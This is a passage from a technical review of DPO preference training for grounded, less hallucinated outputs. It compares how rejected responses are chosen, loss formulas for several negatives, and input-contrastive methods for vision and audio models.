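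They generate rejected questions as in SCOPE, but replace the pretrained model with one they fine-tuned to write clarifying questions from the query alone. This model has learned the form of such questions but has no access to the passages. Training then weights the DPO loss and the ordinary fine-tuning loss equally. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on ClariQ, a set of ambiguous search queries. AlignScore measures how well the passages support each question after a script has turned it into a statement, and recall measures how much of the content of the passages and reference question appears in the output.

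| Training | AlignScore | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 51.3 | 53.2 |
| DPO, rejected questions from the generic pretrained model | 50.8 | 50.7 |
| DPO, rejected questions from the query-only model | 52.4 | 55.8 |

Preference training was slightly worse than none with the generic model and slightly better than none with the query-only model. Training with the query-only model also raised AlignScore by 2.3 to 2.6 points on the three other datasets. GPT-4 judged the outputs before and after DPO equally faithful in 30 to 72 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. It preferred the DPO version in most of the remaining cases, although the difference was not significant on one dataset.

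Kebir and colleagues used α = 0.7, which is above the best range for SCOPE, but the two results may not conflict. α is the share of tokens that come from the model without the input, and the effect of each such token depends on how different the two models are. If both can write a sensible question about the query, a larger share is needed to produce the same distance. The value also complicates the comparison, because the earlier results suggest that the generic model's questions would have been too easy if they also used 0.7. A fair test would choose α separately for each model.

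Not all of the rejected questions are clear failures. For a query about angular cheilitis, a skin condition, the example at α = 0.7 is "What works to treat this", which is vague and badly formed but contains nothing made up. Some of the improvement may come from rejecting clumsy questions.

### Studies that grade difficulty

Another way to define the scale is by how easily a rejected response fools a judge. A response can be worded much like the chosen one and still be easy to reject, or differ in most of its words and be convincing.

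*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to code completion, where a model fills a gap in a program. Three OpenAI models wrote plausible but wrong completions, for example calls to methods that do not exist. Three other models judged each completion without being told that it was wrong, and the share of them that accepted it determined its difficulty. After training on 5,000 examples from a single level, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B reproduced the developer's code exactly in 32.7 per cent of test cases for the easy examples, 37.4 for the medium and 37.7 for the hard.

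These figures come from supervised fine-tuning on the correct completions, which did not use the rejected responses. The hallucinations only determined which gaps went into which group, so the result concerns which gaps to train on and does not directly support using harder rejected responses. All three models also did worse than the untrained one, which scored 42.9 per cent, and in an earlier run with about 16,600 examples per group the differences were under 1 point. Exact match also measures correctness, so a completion that fits the surrounding program but differs from the developer's counts as a failure.

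The same paper has a more relevant comparison, in which Erfanian and colleagues trained models on about 100,000 examples of all difficulties.

| Training of the 7B model | Exact match (%) | After cutting extra lines (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9 | 48.8 |
| Fine-tuning on correct completions | 61.7 | 61.8 |
| DPO on the pairs | 24.2 | 25.8 |
| ORPO on the pairs | 62.4 | 62.4 |

Erfanian and colleagues attribute DPO's failure to the model writing past the end of the gap. But cutting each answer to the right number of lines recovers less than 2 points, so most of the failure must have another cause. Many of these pairs differ in a single name, and DPO may have made both completions less likely. ORPO, a preference method that includes the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response, succeeded on the same pairs. This fits that explanation, because the fine-tuning term keeps the correct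 completion probable. Convincing near-copies may therefore be usable only with a loss that keeps the chosen response probable.

Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching with Lies*, use graded hallucinations as rejected responses, but to train detectors, which judge whether a given answer is hallucinated. They scored each hallucinated answer with MiniCheck, a fact-checking model that estimates how likely the context is to support it. A higher score means a more convincing hallucination. They discarded answers below 0.25 and trained Llama-3.2 models with DPO on the rest, from least to most convincing. The scores below are F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, in per cent.

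| Model and order of training | MedHallu (medical) | HaluEval (general) |
|---|---|---|
| 1B, random | 52.8 | 44.6 |
| 1B, easy to hard | 66.4 | 61.1 |
| 3B, random | 69.4 | 63.1 |
| 3B, easy to hard | 75.9 | 75.3 |

The 1B result on MedHallu is misleading. If half the answers are hallucinated, as the model's other scores imply, a detector that always answered "hallucinated" would have an F1 of 66.7. The trained 1B model had an F1 of 66.4 and an accuracy of 52.7 per cent, so it had probably learned little more than to label almost every answer hallucinated. The 3B result is more convincing, with accuracy rising from 56.6 per cent before training to 78.2 per cent after.

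For the 3B model, the most convincing hallucinations were useful. Removing those scoring above 0.75 lowered the average F1 from 75.6 to 71.2, while keeping the least convincing ones, scoring below 0.25, lowered it to 74.3. Pandit and colleagues also compared their hallucinated answers with a model's ordinary wrong answers and found an advantage of about 4 points for the hallucinated answers on MedHallu. The true difference is unclear because they report 72.9 for the 3B model in that comparison but 75.9 in their main results. In their example, the ordinary wrong answer is that chemotherapy "has no role" in treating a certain cancer. That answer still addresses the question, so the comparison is between more and less convincing hallucinations and includes no irrelevant responses.

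A model that has learned to recognise hallucinations in finished answers may still produce them, because it has to generate each word before the rest of the answer exists.

Research on mathematics offers a rough analogy. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write convincing solutions with wrong final answers, then used these as the rejected responses for three other models. This gave better average scores than using the models' own wrong solutions, and it was the only type of rejected response that improved all three models when they had already been through reinforcement learning. The gain for Qwen2.5-7B was about 2 per cent. The tests measure whether the final answer is correct, not whether a source supports it. However, Di and colleagues could verify that each rejected solution was wrong, so they could make it very convincing without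 mislabelling the pair, which is a weakness of SCOPE at low α.

### The argument that the chosen response matters more

All of this work assumes that the choice of rejected response matters. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the quality of the chosen response matters most and that the rejected one often makes little difference. If that also holds for grounding, developers should focus on checking the chosen responses and use whatever rejected responses are easiest to produce.

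Part of their argument is that DPO has no direct way to promote a good answer that never appears in the data, and that making the rejected responses worse does not add one to the data. They prove that a gradient step leaves the probability of such an answer unchanged. In real models, which share parameters across answers, this is only approximately true at best, as likelihood displacement shows.

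Their central result describes the model that minimises the DPO loss. Let π_c and π_r be the distributions of chosen and rejected responses for an input, and assume that the two responses in a pair are independent draws. Then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the right-hand side reduces to π_c, so the trained model reproduces the distribution of the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen responses limit how good the model can become. They also argue that two sets of rejected responses can have similar effects if they differ only in regions where good answers are rare. Once the rejected response is sufficiently worse than the chosen one, changing how it is wrong should matter little. They accept that DPO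 gets almost no training signal when the chosen and rejected distributions are nearly identical.

DPO becomes roughly the same as supervised fine-tuning when β is small and the current model generates new rejected responses throughout training. A small β gives every pair a gradient weight near 0.5. The average push against the rejected responses is then close to zero, because the model generates them in proportion to their probability and their gradients cancel out. Only the push towards the chosen response and a penalty for moving away from the reference model remain. This is consistent with the degraded text in SCOPE at low α, because SCOPE generates its rejected responses only once, and the cancellation stops as the model changes.

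The experiments point the same way. Pan and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning.

- With the chosen responses fixed, changing the quality of the rejected ones had little effect on performance.
- With the rejected responses fixed, better chosen ones consistently improved it.
- With the quality gap between the two held constant, pairs of higher absolute quality worked better.

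They also cite an experiment by Khaki and colleagues (2024), who generated several answers to each prompt and used the best as the chosen response. Rejecting the worst answer worked about as well as rejecting a random one. On this view, large contrasts seem to help mainly because developers create them by finding better chosen responses.

### Whether the argument applies to grounding

The formula itself does not favour the chosen response. Take a grounded answer g and a hallucinated answer h to the same input. Dividing one probability by the other gives

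$$\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(g)}{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(h)} = \left(\frac{\pi_c(g)}{\pi_c(h)} \cdot \frac{\pi_r(h)}{\pi_r(g)}\right)^{1/\beta} \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(g)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(h)}$$

The chosen and rejected distributions enter the formula symmetrically. In the patient example, g is the answer "antibiotics" and h is "amoxicillin". If the rejected responses are football reports in which g and h are equally rare, the second fraction is 1. If the chosen responses also contain g twice as often as h and β is 0.1, the odds in favour of g rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Irrelevant rejected responses are then good enough in theory, because the two answers already differ in frequency among the chosen responses.

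If the chosen responses contain g and h equally often, using football reports as the rejected responses leaves the odds unchanged. Rejected responses that contain h twice as often as g would raise the odds by the same factor of 1,024. The theory therefore suggests that the rejected response matters most when the chosen responses are unreliable. Even with clean chosen responses, training may not reach the result the formula describes, because the formula assumes a fully trained model with unlimited data, and the gradient weight of an irrelevant pair can vanish long before that point.

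XSum is a good test of this because so many of its reference summaries are unreliable. Fine-tuning on them gave an AlignScore of 56.3. SCOPE used the same kind of summary as its chosen responses and reached 65.1, so the improvement cannot have come from better chosen responses. The independence assumption also holds here, since SCOPE generates each rejected response without using the reference, but it fails for edited near-copies such as those in *TrueBrief*.

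Duong and colleagues also ran, in effect, the first of the three experiments above on a grounding task. They kept the chosen responses fixed and changed only α. Depending on its value, the result was degraded text, a clear gain or no gain. Chaubey and colleagues also kept the chosen responses fixed, and found that hallucinated rejected responses worked better than irrelevant ones. These results conflict with the claim that the rejected response has little effect, at least for grounding.

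The difference in tasks may explain this. In general instruction following, a worse answer is usually worse in several ways, and almost any on-topic answer from a weaker model will have some of those faults, so the rejected response's quality may have little effect on what the trained model can learn from it. Grounding is a narrower property, and a rejected response that is off-topic or happens to be grounded contains no example of a grounding error.

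The larger models in *TrueBrief* provide the strongest support for Pan and colleagues within grounding. DPO and fine-tuning on the correct summaries alone scored the same for faithfulness at 3 billion parameters (0.93) and at 7 billion (0.96). DPO scored 0.04 higher at 0.5 billion and 0.02 higher at 1.5 billion. Lakara and colleagues conclude that preference training helps small models most, but model size cannot be the whole explanation, because SCOPE produced large gains at 7 and 13 billion parameters. The larger *TrueBrief* models already scored above 0.9 before either kind of training, and imitating the reference summaries was enough to bring them close to the maximum. Llama-2 had learned to add unsupported details from the XSum summaries, and training it further to imitate them would not have stopped this.

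## Several rejected responses at once: formulas, weights and results

An ordinary DPO pair has one rejected response, but a developer can set several against the same chosen response, for example a hallucinated one and an irrelevant one. This requires a loss that combines them, and researchers have used three designs. In one, an easy rejected response can weaken the training signal from a plausible one. In experiments, using more rejected responses hasn't consistently improved results. Adding a second kind of informative error has helped slightly, while adding easier or more heavily altered responses has mostly made no difference or lowered scores.

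### Three ways to combine them

Suppose that a chosen response y_c comes with K rejected responses, y_1 to y_K. The simplest design treats them as K separate pairs and adds up the ordinary DPO losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_c) - \rho(y_i)]\big)$$

Each pair has its own margin and gradient weight. Lakara and colleagues call this method Sep-DPO. With three rejected summaries for each article, it triples the number of training pairs.

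The second design puts a weighted sum of the rejected log-ratios inside a single sigmoid:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{shared}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\Big[\rho(y_c) - \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\,\rho(y_i)\Big]$$

The developer sets the weights w_i, which normally add up to 1. Huang and colleagues and Chaubey and colleagues both use this design, as do Lakara and colleagues in a loss they call Add-DPO. In effect, it compares the chosen response with an imaginary answer whose score is the weighted average of the rejected scores. The gradient is

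$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{shared}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\Big[\nabla_\theta\,\rho(y_c) - \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\,\nabla_\theta\,\rho(y_i)\Big]$$

There is only one gradient weight, σ(−m), and all the responses share it.

The third design is a softmax over all the responses. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, derive it for language models that recommend music, films and books. They start from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two answers. In this model, a judge picks each answer as the best with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is its score. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the judge picks the chosen response:

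$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -\log \frac{e^{\beta\rho(y_c)}}{e^{\beta\rho(y_c)} + \sum_{j} e^{\beta\rho(y_j)}}$$

The judge doesn't rank the rejected responses against each other. With only one of them, the formula reduces to ordinary DPO. The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -\beta \sum_{i=1}^{K} q_i\,\big[\nabla_\theta\,\rho(y_c) - \nabla_\theta\,\rho(y_i)\big], \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{\beta\rho(y_i)}}{e^{\beta\rho(y_c)} + \sum_{j} e^{\beta\rho(y_j)}}$$

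Each rejected response therefore has its own factor q_i, which is larger for responses whose probability has fallen less. The softmax also takes less compute than separate pairs, because the model processes the chosen response only once. With three rejected responses, the model processes four responses per example instead of six.

### How an easy response can mask a plausible one

The designs differ most when one rejected response is much easier than another. Suppose β is 0.1 and the chosen response's log-ratio is 0. The hallucinated response has a log-ratio of −5 and a weight of 0.7, and the irrelevant one has a log-ratio of −100 and a weight of 0.3. The shared margin is 0.1 × (0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 100), or 3.35, and about 90 per cent of it comes from the irrelevant response.

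The table shows how strongly each loss then pushes the responses, leaving out the constant β.

| Loss | Against the hallucinated response | Against the irrelevant response | Towards the chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum in one sigmoid | 0.024 | 0.010 | 0.034 |
| Softmax | 0.38 | 0.00003 | 0.38 |
| Separate pairs | 0.38 | 0.00005 | 0.38 |

On its own, the hallucinated response would have a factor of 0.38. The shared sigmoid cuts this to 0.024 because the example counts as nearly solved under this loss. The irrelevant response still receives 30 per cent of the training signal against rejected responses, no matter how improbable it has become. Under the other two losses, training on the irrelevant response almost stops.

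The shared loss can fall even while the hallucinated response becomes more probable. If that response's log-ratio were +5 instead of −5, it would be about 150 times as probable as at the start of training. The shared margin would still be 2.65, and the loss would have fallen from 0.69 to 0.07. The softmax loss would start at 1.10 and could not fall below 0.97 until the hallucinated response became less probable or the chosen one more probable.

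This may explain why adding an irrelevant response slightly lowered the scores in Chaubey and colleagues' emotion experiment, but the explanation is derived from the formula, not measured. It also depends on how far the log-ratios move. Chaubey and colleagues trained for one pass at a low learning rate (5 × 10⁻⁷), so the log-ratios of their irrelevant responses may never have come close to −100. At a log-ratio of −20, the factor for the hallucinated response would be 0.20. Most of the drop from 0.38 would then come from the weight of 0.7, which alone lowers the factor to 0.26.

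One weakness of the softmax is that it concentrates on mislabelled responses. Suppose two responses are labelled as hallucinated, but one is grounded. If the real hallucination has fallen to −10 and the grounded answer is still at 0, the softmax directs 73 per cent of the push against rejected responses at the grounded answer. A shared sigmoid with equal weights would direct 50 per cent at it. This could matter in practice, because when Chaubey and colleagues had people check hallucinated responses, 14 per cent lacked majority support.

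### Differences between the published formulas

The formula differs slightly among the three papers that use a shared sigmoid. Huang and colleagues replace the rejected log-ratio in the ordinary DPO formula with the weighted sum. β multiplies every log-ratio, so with β at 0.1 the coefficients are 0.1 for the chosen response, 0.07 for the "relevant" rejected response and 0.03 for the "irrelevant" one.

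In the main text of their paper, Chaubey and colleagues multiply the chosen log-ratio by β but leave β out of the rejected sum. As written, with β at 0.1 and both weights at 0.5, the formula would push against the rejected responses ten times as strongly in total as towards the chosen one. The omission is probably a misprint, because the appendix gives the loss for the full method with β outside the whole bracket, but it is hard to be certain without the training code. The discrepancy matters most for the Vista-DPO† baseline and the version without the text-only penalty, because they refer to the main-text formula when describing both.

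Lakara and colleagues describe Add-DPO as averaging over the rejected responses, but the printed formula divides the sum of three log-ratios by four. This gives each rejected response a weight of 0.25, for a total of 0.75 instead of 1. The code may differ from the printed formula.

- The constant Z(x) no longer cancels completely, so the loss doesn't follow exactly from the preference model behind DPO.
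- The gradients from a shared opening no longer cancel either. A quarter of the push towards the chosen response remains, so training makes the opening more probable.

The second effect might help, because the rejected summaries are edited copies of the chosen one and near-copies can cause displacement. The paper doesn't compare this version with a true average.

### Evidence from recommendation systems

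Recommendation is a useful test of these losses because rejected responses are plentiful and mostly easy to distinguish from the chosen one. The model reads a list of items a user has chosen before and picks the next one from a set of candidates. Any other item can serve as a rejected response.

In *DynamicPO*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied DMPO, a loss that uses the shared sigmoid with equal weights. As they added rejected items, accuracy first improved and then dropped sharply, although the training loss kept falling. The share of rejected items to which the model gave about the same probability as the right item, or a higher one, rose from 6.3 per cent early in training to 7.6 per cent later, so the model was getting slightly worse at the comparisons that mattered.

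One would expect this pattern if easy responses were masking hard ones. Hu and colleagues explain it somewhat differently, saying that the easy items dominate the average gradient because there are so many of them. The shared gradient weight would add to that problem, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

To address this, they reselect the rejected items at each step. If the model assigns any of them a higher probability than the right item, it trains only on those. Otherwise, a clustering algorithm sorts the items into three groups by log-probability, and the model trains on the most probable group. The method also adjusts β for each selected item, lowering it for harder ones. Hu and colleagues report that this prevented the drop in accuracy and improved results on three datasets.

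Chen and colleagues compared the softmax with separate pairs. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model's first choice was the item the user chose next.

| Training | LastFM (music) | MovieLens (films) | Goodreads (books) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rejected item | 63.4 | 49.5 | 63.8 |
| Three rejected items, separate pairs | 64.1 | 49.5 | 66.3 |
| Three rejected items, softmax | 64.8 | 52.6 | 66.6 |

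The softmax did best on all three datasets, by small margins. The MovieLens scores are all multiples of 1/95, which suggests a test set of 95 users. If so, the softmax's lead there is three correct recommendations.

With the softmax, accuracy on LastFM kept improving as the number of rejected items rose from 1 to 15, the highest number tested. The log-ratio of the correct title rose more, and more steadily, than under ordinary DPO, so there was no sign of displacement.

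The two studies fit the derivation, since the shared sigmoid deteriorated with many rejected items and the softmax did not. But they used different settings, and neither is about grounding. An item's title is a few words long, and a randomly chosen title is wrong in a much simpler way than a summary that includes an invented drug.

### Choosing the weights

With a shared sigmoid, the developer must decide how much each kind of rejected response counts. Huang and colleagues set the weights to 0.7 for "relevant" responses and 0.3 for "irrelevant" ones. They also tested other weights on the EventHallusion benchmark, but they give the results only as a plot. They conclude that the weights need careful tuning.

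Chaubey and colleagues tried five splits of the weight between misattributed and hallucinated responses, from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.9 and 0.1. Giving either type more weight made the model better at rejecting the matching kind of cue, misattributed or invented. This is expected, because the weights directly set each response's share of the gradient. They settled on 0.5 for each. For the versions with an irrelevant response, they adopted the weight of 0.3 from Huang and colleagues and report no other value.

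Both teams tuned their weights on benchmarks they also used to report their main results, so those results may be slightly too favourable. The sweep on the emotion data is still useful because it shows a trade-off between two kinds of error, not just the best setting. A developer who knows which error a model makes more often, or which does more harm, could give that error more weight.

The nominal weights can also be misleading, because they apply to log-ratios, which are sums over tokens. In the worked example, the irrelevant response had 30 per cent of the weight but supplied 90 per cent of the margin. A long rejected response can also dominate the margin, since it has more tokens whose probability can fall. Dividing each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response would reduce the effect of length, but a response that is much easier to reject than the others could still dominate.

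### Whether one rejected response is enough

Lakara and colleagues made the most direct comparison of losses on a grounding task, training their news summarisers with either one rejected summary or three. The table gives the share of supported statements in the models' own summaries.

| Training | 0.5B model | 1.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| DPO, one rejected summary | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
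| Three, separate pairs (Sep-DPO) | 0.74 | – | – |
| Three, weighted sum (Add-DPO) | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Three, softmax (PL-DPO) | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

They conclude that "less is more" and suggest that extra rejected responses add noise and ambiguity. Training with a single rejected summary scored highest for the two smaller models, but the standard deviations are 0.04 to 0.05 for the smallest model and 0.02 for the next. At 3 billion parameters, the methods score almost the same. For the smallest model, separate pairs also scored close to ordinary DPO on a combined measure of faithfulness and completeness (0.64 against 0.65).

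The comparison also changes the severity of the errors along with the number of rejected responses. Lakara and colleagues made three rejected summaries by rewriting one sentence in the first, half the sentences in the second and up to all of them in the third. The smallest model scored 0.77 with light additions alone and 0.71 with heavy ones, so its score of 0.74 with a mixture is about what one would expect if severity mattered but the number of responses did not.

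The shared sigmoid probably doesn't explain the lower scores. Lakara and colleagues set β to 0.5, so easy responses should mask harder ones sooner than at 0.1. If the three log-ratios were −5, −20 and −40, the factor for the least altered summary would be about 0.0001 under Add-DPO and 0.08 under the softmax. Yet the softmax did no better than Add-DPO for the smallest model. Lakara and colleagues also chose β using ordinary DPO and reused it for the other losses, which might have done better with a different value.

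In the emotion experiment, by contrast, a second rejected response improved most scores when it contained a different informative error, but not when it was irrelevant. Both versions had two rejected responses per question, so the number of responses alone cannot explain the improvement.

### Several rejected images

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, use several rejected inputs instead of several rejected responses. Their method, MISP-DPO, keeps the chosen answer fixed and trains the model to give it a higher probability with the right image than with any of three others. It uses the softmax loss, with each log-ratio calculated for the same answer but a different image. It also adds an ordinary DPO loss on a pair of answers, and the two losses have equal weight.

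The method selects the rejected images from COCO, a large public collection of photographs, in the following steps.

1. CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors, encodes the prompt, the right image and the candidates.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes data using a small number of active features, breaks down the difference between each candidate and the right image.
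3. A candidate scores highly if the difference activates these features strongly or if the autoencoder has trouble reconstructing it.
4. The method picks images one at a time, giving a bonus to those that differ from the right image in a new way.

The next table gives hallucination rates in per cent on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions about images, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini. The similar images were the candidates closest to the correct image.

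| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0 | 18.1 | 22.3 |
| DPO on answers only | 37.5 | 11.5 | 18.8 |
| With three random images | 36.5 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| With three similar images | – | 12.5 | 19.8 |
| With three selected images | 32.3 | 11.5 | 13.5 |

Adding three random images helped the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model slightly, made almost no difference to LLaVA and made the larger Qwen model worse. Selected images did better than random ones for all three models, by three to five answers out of 96. On HallusionBench, another test of visual hallucination, they did better by 0.5 to 1.6 points in overall accuracy. These differences are small, but they all favour the selected images, and the number of images was the same. Which images the model sees therefore seems to matter more than having three of them.

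This still doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the selection also favours images that are difficult for the autoencoder. The results for similar images suggest that closeness to the right image is not enough, but these images gave better results than random ones for one model and worse results for the other.

Li and colleagues also varied the number of selected images. Three gave the best results, one or two were too few, and five lowered the HallusionBench score. They attribute the decline to redundant or low-quality images. Since the method picks the most useful candidates first, the fourth and fifth images are likely to be less useful than the first three. As in the summarisation experiment, the quality of the rejected examples changed along with their number.

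### Separating number from variety

The table puts the evidence on number side by side.

| Study | Number compared | Best result | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakara and colleagues | One or three summaries | One, with a near tie for the largest model | The extra summaries were more heavily altered |
| Chaubey and colleagues | One or two responses | Two, if both were informative | The second response had a different kind of error |
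| Li and colleagues | One to five images | Three | Later images ranked lower in the selection |
| Chen and colleagues | 1 to 15 items, softmax | 15 | Little, since the items were random |

Only the recommendation study varies the number fairly cleanly, and it is the furthest from grounding. An experiment on grounding would need to hold the severity of the errors constant and compare at least four versions of the same training data:

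- one rejected response per input, always with the same kind of error, such as a wrong name;
- three per input, all with that kind of error but with different wrong names;
- three per input, each with a different kind of error;
- one per input, with the kind of error varying from one input to the next.

If the second version did better than the first, that would show that the number of responses matters in itself. If the third did better than the second, that would show that variety matters too. The fourth would show whether a model needs to see the different errors side by side or only somewhere in the dataset. A fair comparison would use the same loss throughout, tune β separately for each version and repeat each run several times.

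The fourth version is the simplest way to provide variety, because it works with ordinary DPO and needs no weights. Chaubey and colleagues used it for their ordinary DPO baseline, but that baseline differed from their full method in too many other ways to show whether two rejected responses per question are better than one.

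## Pairs that can be told apart without reading the input

A model learns grounding from a preference pair only to the extent that it needs the input to tell the two answers apart. If it can tell them apart by their wording alone, DPO can widen the margin on every pair without the model learning anything about the document, image or sound. This can happen with both irrelevant and hallucinated rejected responses.

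To see why, suppose training multiplies the probability of every answer y by e^{s(y)}, where the score s depends on the answer's wording but not on the input, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The rescaling is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels, and the margin is

$$m = \beta\,[s(y_c) - s(y_r)]$$

If the chosen answers in a dataset share some feature that the rejected ones lack, such as shorter sentences, the model can bring the loss close to zero just by favouring that feature, without using the input x.

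### Examples from the patient record

Style is one way to tell the two responses apart. Suppose a language model edits the chosen response about the pneumonia patient into "It is worth noting that the patient is currently receiving amoxicillin". The claim is hallucinated, but the model in training can reject the response because of its opening words. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization* when they used GPT-4o-mini to edit questions. The edited questions differed in distribution from the originals, and performance fell. They then used rules and a measure of word similarity to keep the sentence structure the same.

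A model can also use general knowledge to reject a detail that would be improbable for any patient, such as "the patient is being treated with leeches". Amoxicillin is a better invented detail because it is a common treatment. But if the chosen responses always say "antibiotics" and the rejected ones always name a drug, the model can learn never to name drugs. The dataset therefore also needs records that mention amoxicillin, with "amoxicillin" in the chosen response.

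A model can sometimes reject a fluent answer taken from another input without reading the current one. If the question mentions a patient, the model can reject a football report without looking at the patient's record. But "a 60-year-old woman with a broken wrist is given a cast", taken from another patient's record, is as plausible as the chosen response, so the model has to read the record to tell that it is wrong.

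Swapping has a further advantage if the question is always the same and every answer serves once as the chosen response and once as the rejected one. The margins in the formula above then add up to zero across the dataset. Because the DPO loss is a convex function of the margin, the model can bring its average loss below the starting value of 0.69 only by using the record.

The model does not have to read much of the input, though. It can reject the answer about the broken wrist from the patient's sex alone, but to reject "amoxicillin" it has to find the treatment. An irrelevant response can therefore require the model to use the input and still teach it little about checking details.

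A developer can test for clues that reveal the chosen response by training a classifier to pick it from the question and the two answers, with the rest of the input hidden. If the classifier does much better than chance, DPO can use the same clues.

### Training with the images removed

*mDPO* (2024) showed that this happens in practice by training two versions of a vision-language model with DPO, one on the full preference data and one on the same data with all the images removed. The two versions performed about equally well, so most of the benefit of DPO must have come from the text. The paper calls this "unconditional preference", because the model learns which answers are better without relying on the image. *CHiP*, a later method for the same kind of model, reports that ordinary DPO does not separate hallucinated from accurate descriptions well in the model's internal representations.

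DPO on responses alone also did little for models that process sound and video. In *OMNIDPO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built pairs from video clips with sound. For the chosen response, a vision-language model answered a question using the video and a written description of the sound. For the rejected response, it answered without the description. Training Qwen2.5-Omni on these pairs raised its accuracy on questions about sounds from 67.6 to 68.7 per cent but lowered its accuracy on questions about the picture from 74.1 to 71.7 per cent. One possible reason is that the chosen responses mention sounds more often, so the model could learn to mention sounds without using the audio.

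### Keeping the answer and changing the input

A more direct remedy is to keep the answer the same and change the input. The model then has to give the chosen response a higher probability under the original input x than under a rejected input x′, such as an altered image. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{input}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_c \mid x) - \rho(y_c \mid x')]\big)$$

where ρ(y | x) is the log-ratio of answer y under input x. Style, length and general plausibility give nothing away, because the answer is the same on both sides. Any change that makes it equally more probable under both inputs cancels, and the loss stays at 0.69.

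The derivation of DPO does not carry over exactly to pairs that differ in the image, because the constant Z(x) cancels only when both answers have the same input. The loss can also fall while the chosen response becomes less probable under the right image, as long as its probability under the wrong image falls further. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) therefore follows *mDPO* in adding an "anchor", which penalises the model when the chosen response becomes less probable than it was at the start of training. Without the anchor, the share of image descriptions with endless repetition rose from 0.6 to 6.7 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model.

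The VistaDPO formula, as Huang and colleagues print it, differs in that its second term contains the rejected response instead of the chosen one. The answer therefore changes along with the video, and its wording alone can again be enough to tell the pair apart. This may be a misprint, because they list only the chosen response among the quantities that the formula depends on.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues used noisy copies of the video and the sound as rejected inputs. The table shows the effect of each loss on Qwen2.5-Omni. The first two columns give accuracy on AVHBench. The last covers part of another benchmark, CMM, and gives the percentage of questions about absent sounds or events to which the model correctly answered "no".

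| Training | Questions about the picture | Questions about the sound | Absent sounds (CMM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 67.6 | 78.0 |
| Response pairs only | 71.7 | 68.7 | 79.5 |
| Noisy sound only | 80.9 | 76.7 | 82.5 |
| Noisy video only | 82.4 | 66.3 | 63.0 |
| All three | 84.4 | 77.5 | 83.5 |

Noisy sound alone, without any rejected responses, produced almost all of the improvement on questions about sound. The emotion experiment by Chaubey and colleagues did not test this, so the result is useful evidence that rejected inputs can produce most of the improvement. Noisy video alone made the model much worse at rejecting absent sounds, presumably because it had learned to rely more on the picture. A model with several kinds of input probably needs rejected examples of each.

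The results for images are similar, though response pairs contributed more. Wu and colleagues' method, EMPO, combines rejected images, questions and responses. On MMHal-Bench, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a hallucination rate of 25.6 per cent with all three, 32.1 per cent without the rejected responses and 36.6 per cent with ordinary DPO. On Object HalBench, which measures how often descriptions mention absent objects, the corresponding rates were 7.2, 11.2 and 19.1 per cent. EMPO also gives extra weight to the words for key objects, but removing those weights made little difference.

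### Swapping the sound

Baid, Xue and Grauman (2026) argue in *Don't Let the Video Speak* that noise has a weakness as a rejected input because a noisy soundtrack still broadly matches the picture, so it does not stop a model from guessing sounds from what it sees. For example, a model might report a siren because it sees a silent police car. When they gave Video-LLaMA2, an audiovisual model, more video frames, its accuracy on questions about sound fell from 76.8 to 74.0 per cent.

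Their method, audio-contrastive preference optimisation (ACPO), replaces the soundtrack with one from another clip. It uses two kinds of pair.

- In "attribution" pairs, the model sees one clip, hears another and has to describe the sound. The chosen response describes the new sound, and the rejected response describes the picture.
- In "sensitivity" pairs, the answer is the original caption of both picture and sound. The original clip is the chosen input, and the clip with the wrong sound is the rejected one.

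The attribution pairs directly test whether it matters that the model needs the input to tell the responses apart. Baid and colleagues also trained on a version without the swap, where the model could guess the chosen description from the picture. This version had the lowest accuracy of the attribution variants on questions about sound. Even with the swap, a model might tell the two responses apart because one is about sounds and the other about visible things, a problem the sensitivity pairs do not have.

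However, training on sensitivity pairs alone made the model worse at questions about the picture. A likely reason is that the caption describes the picture as well as the sound. When the sound changes, the description of the picture is still correct, but the loss makes the whole caption less probable.

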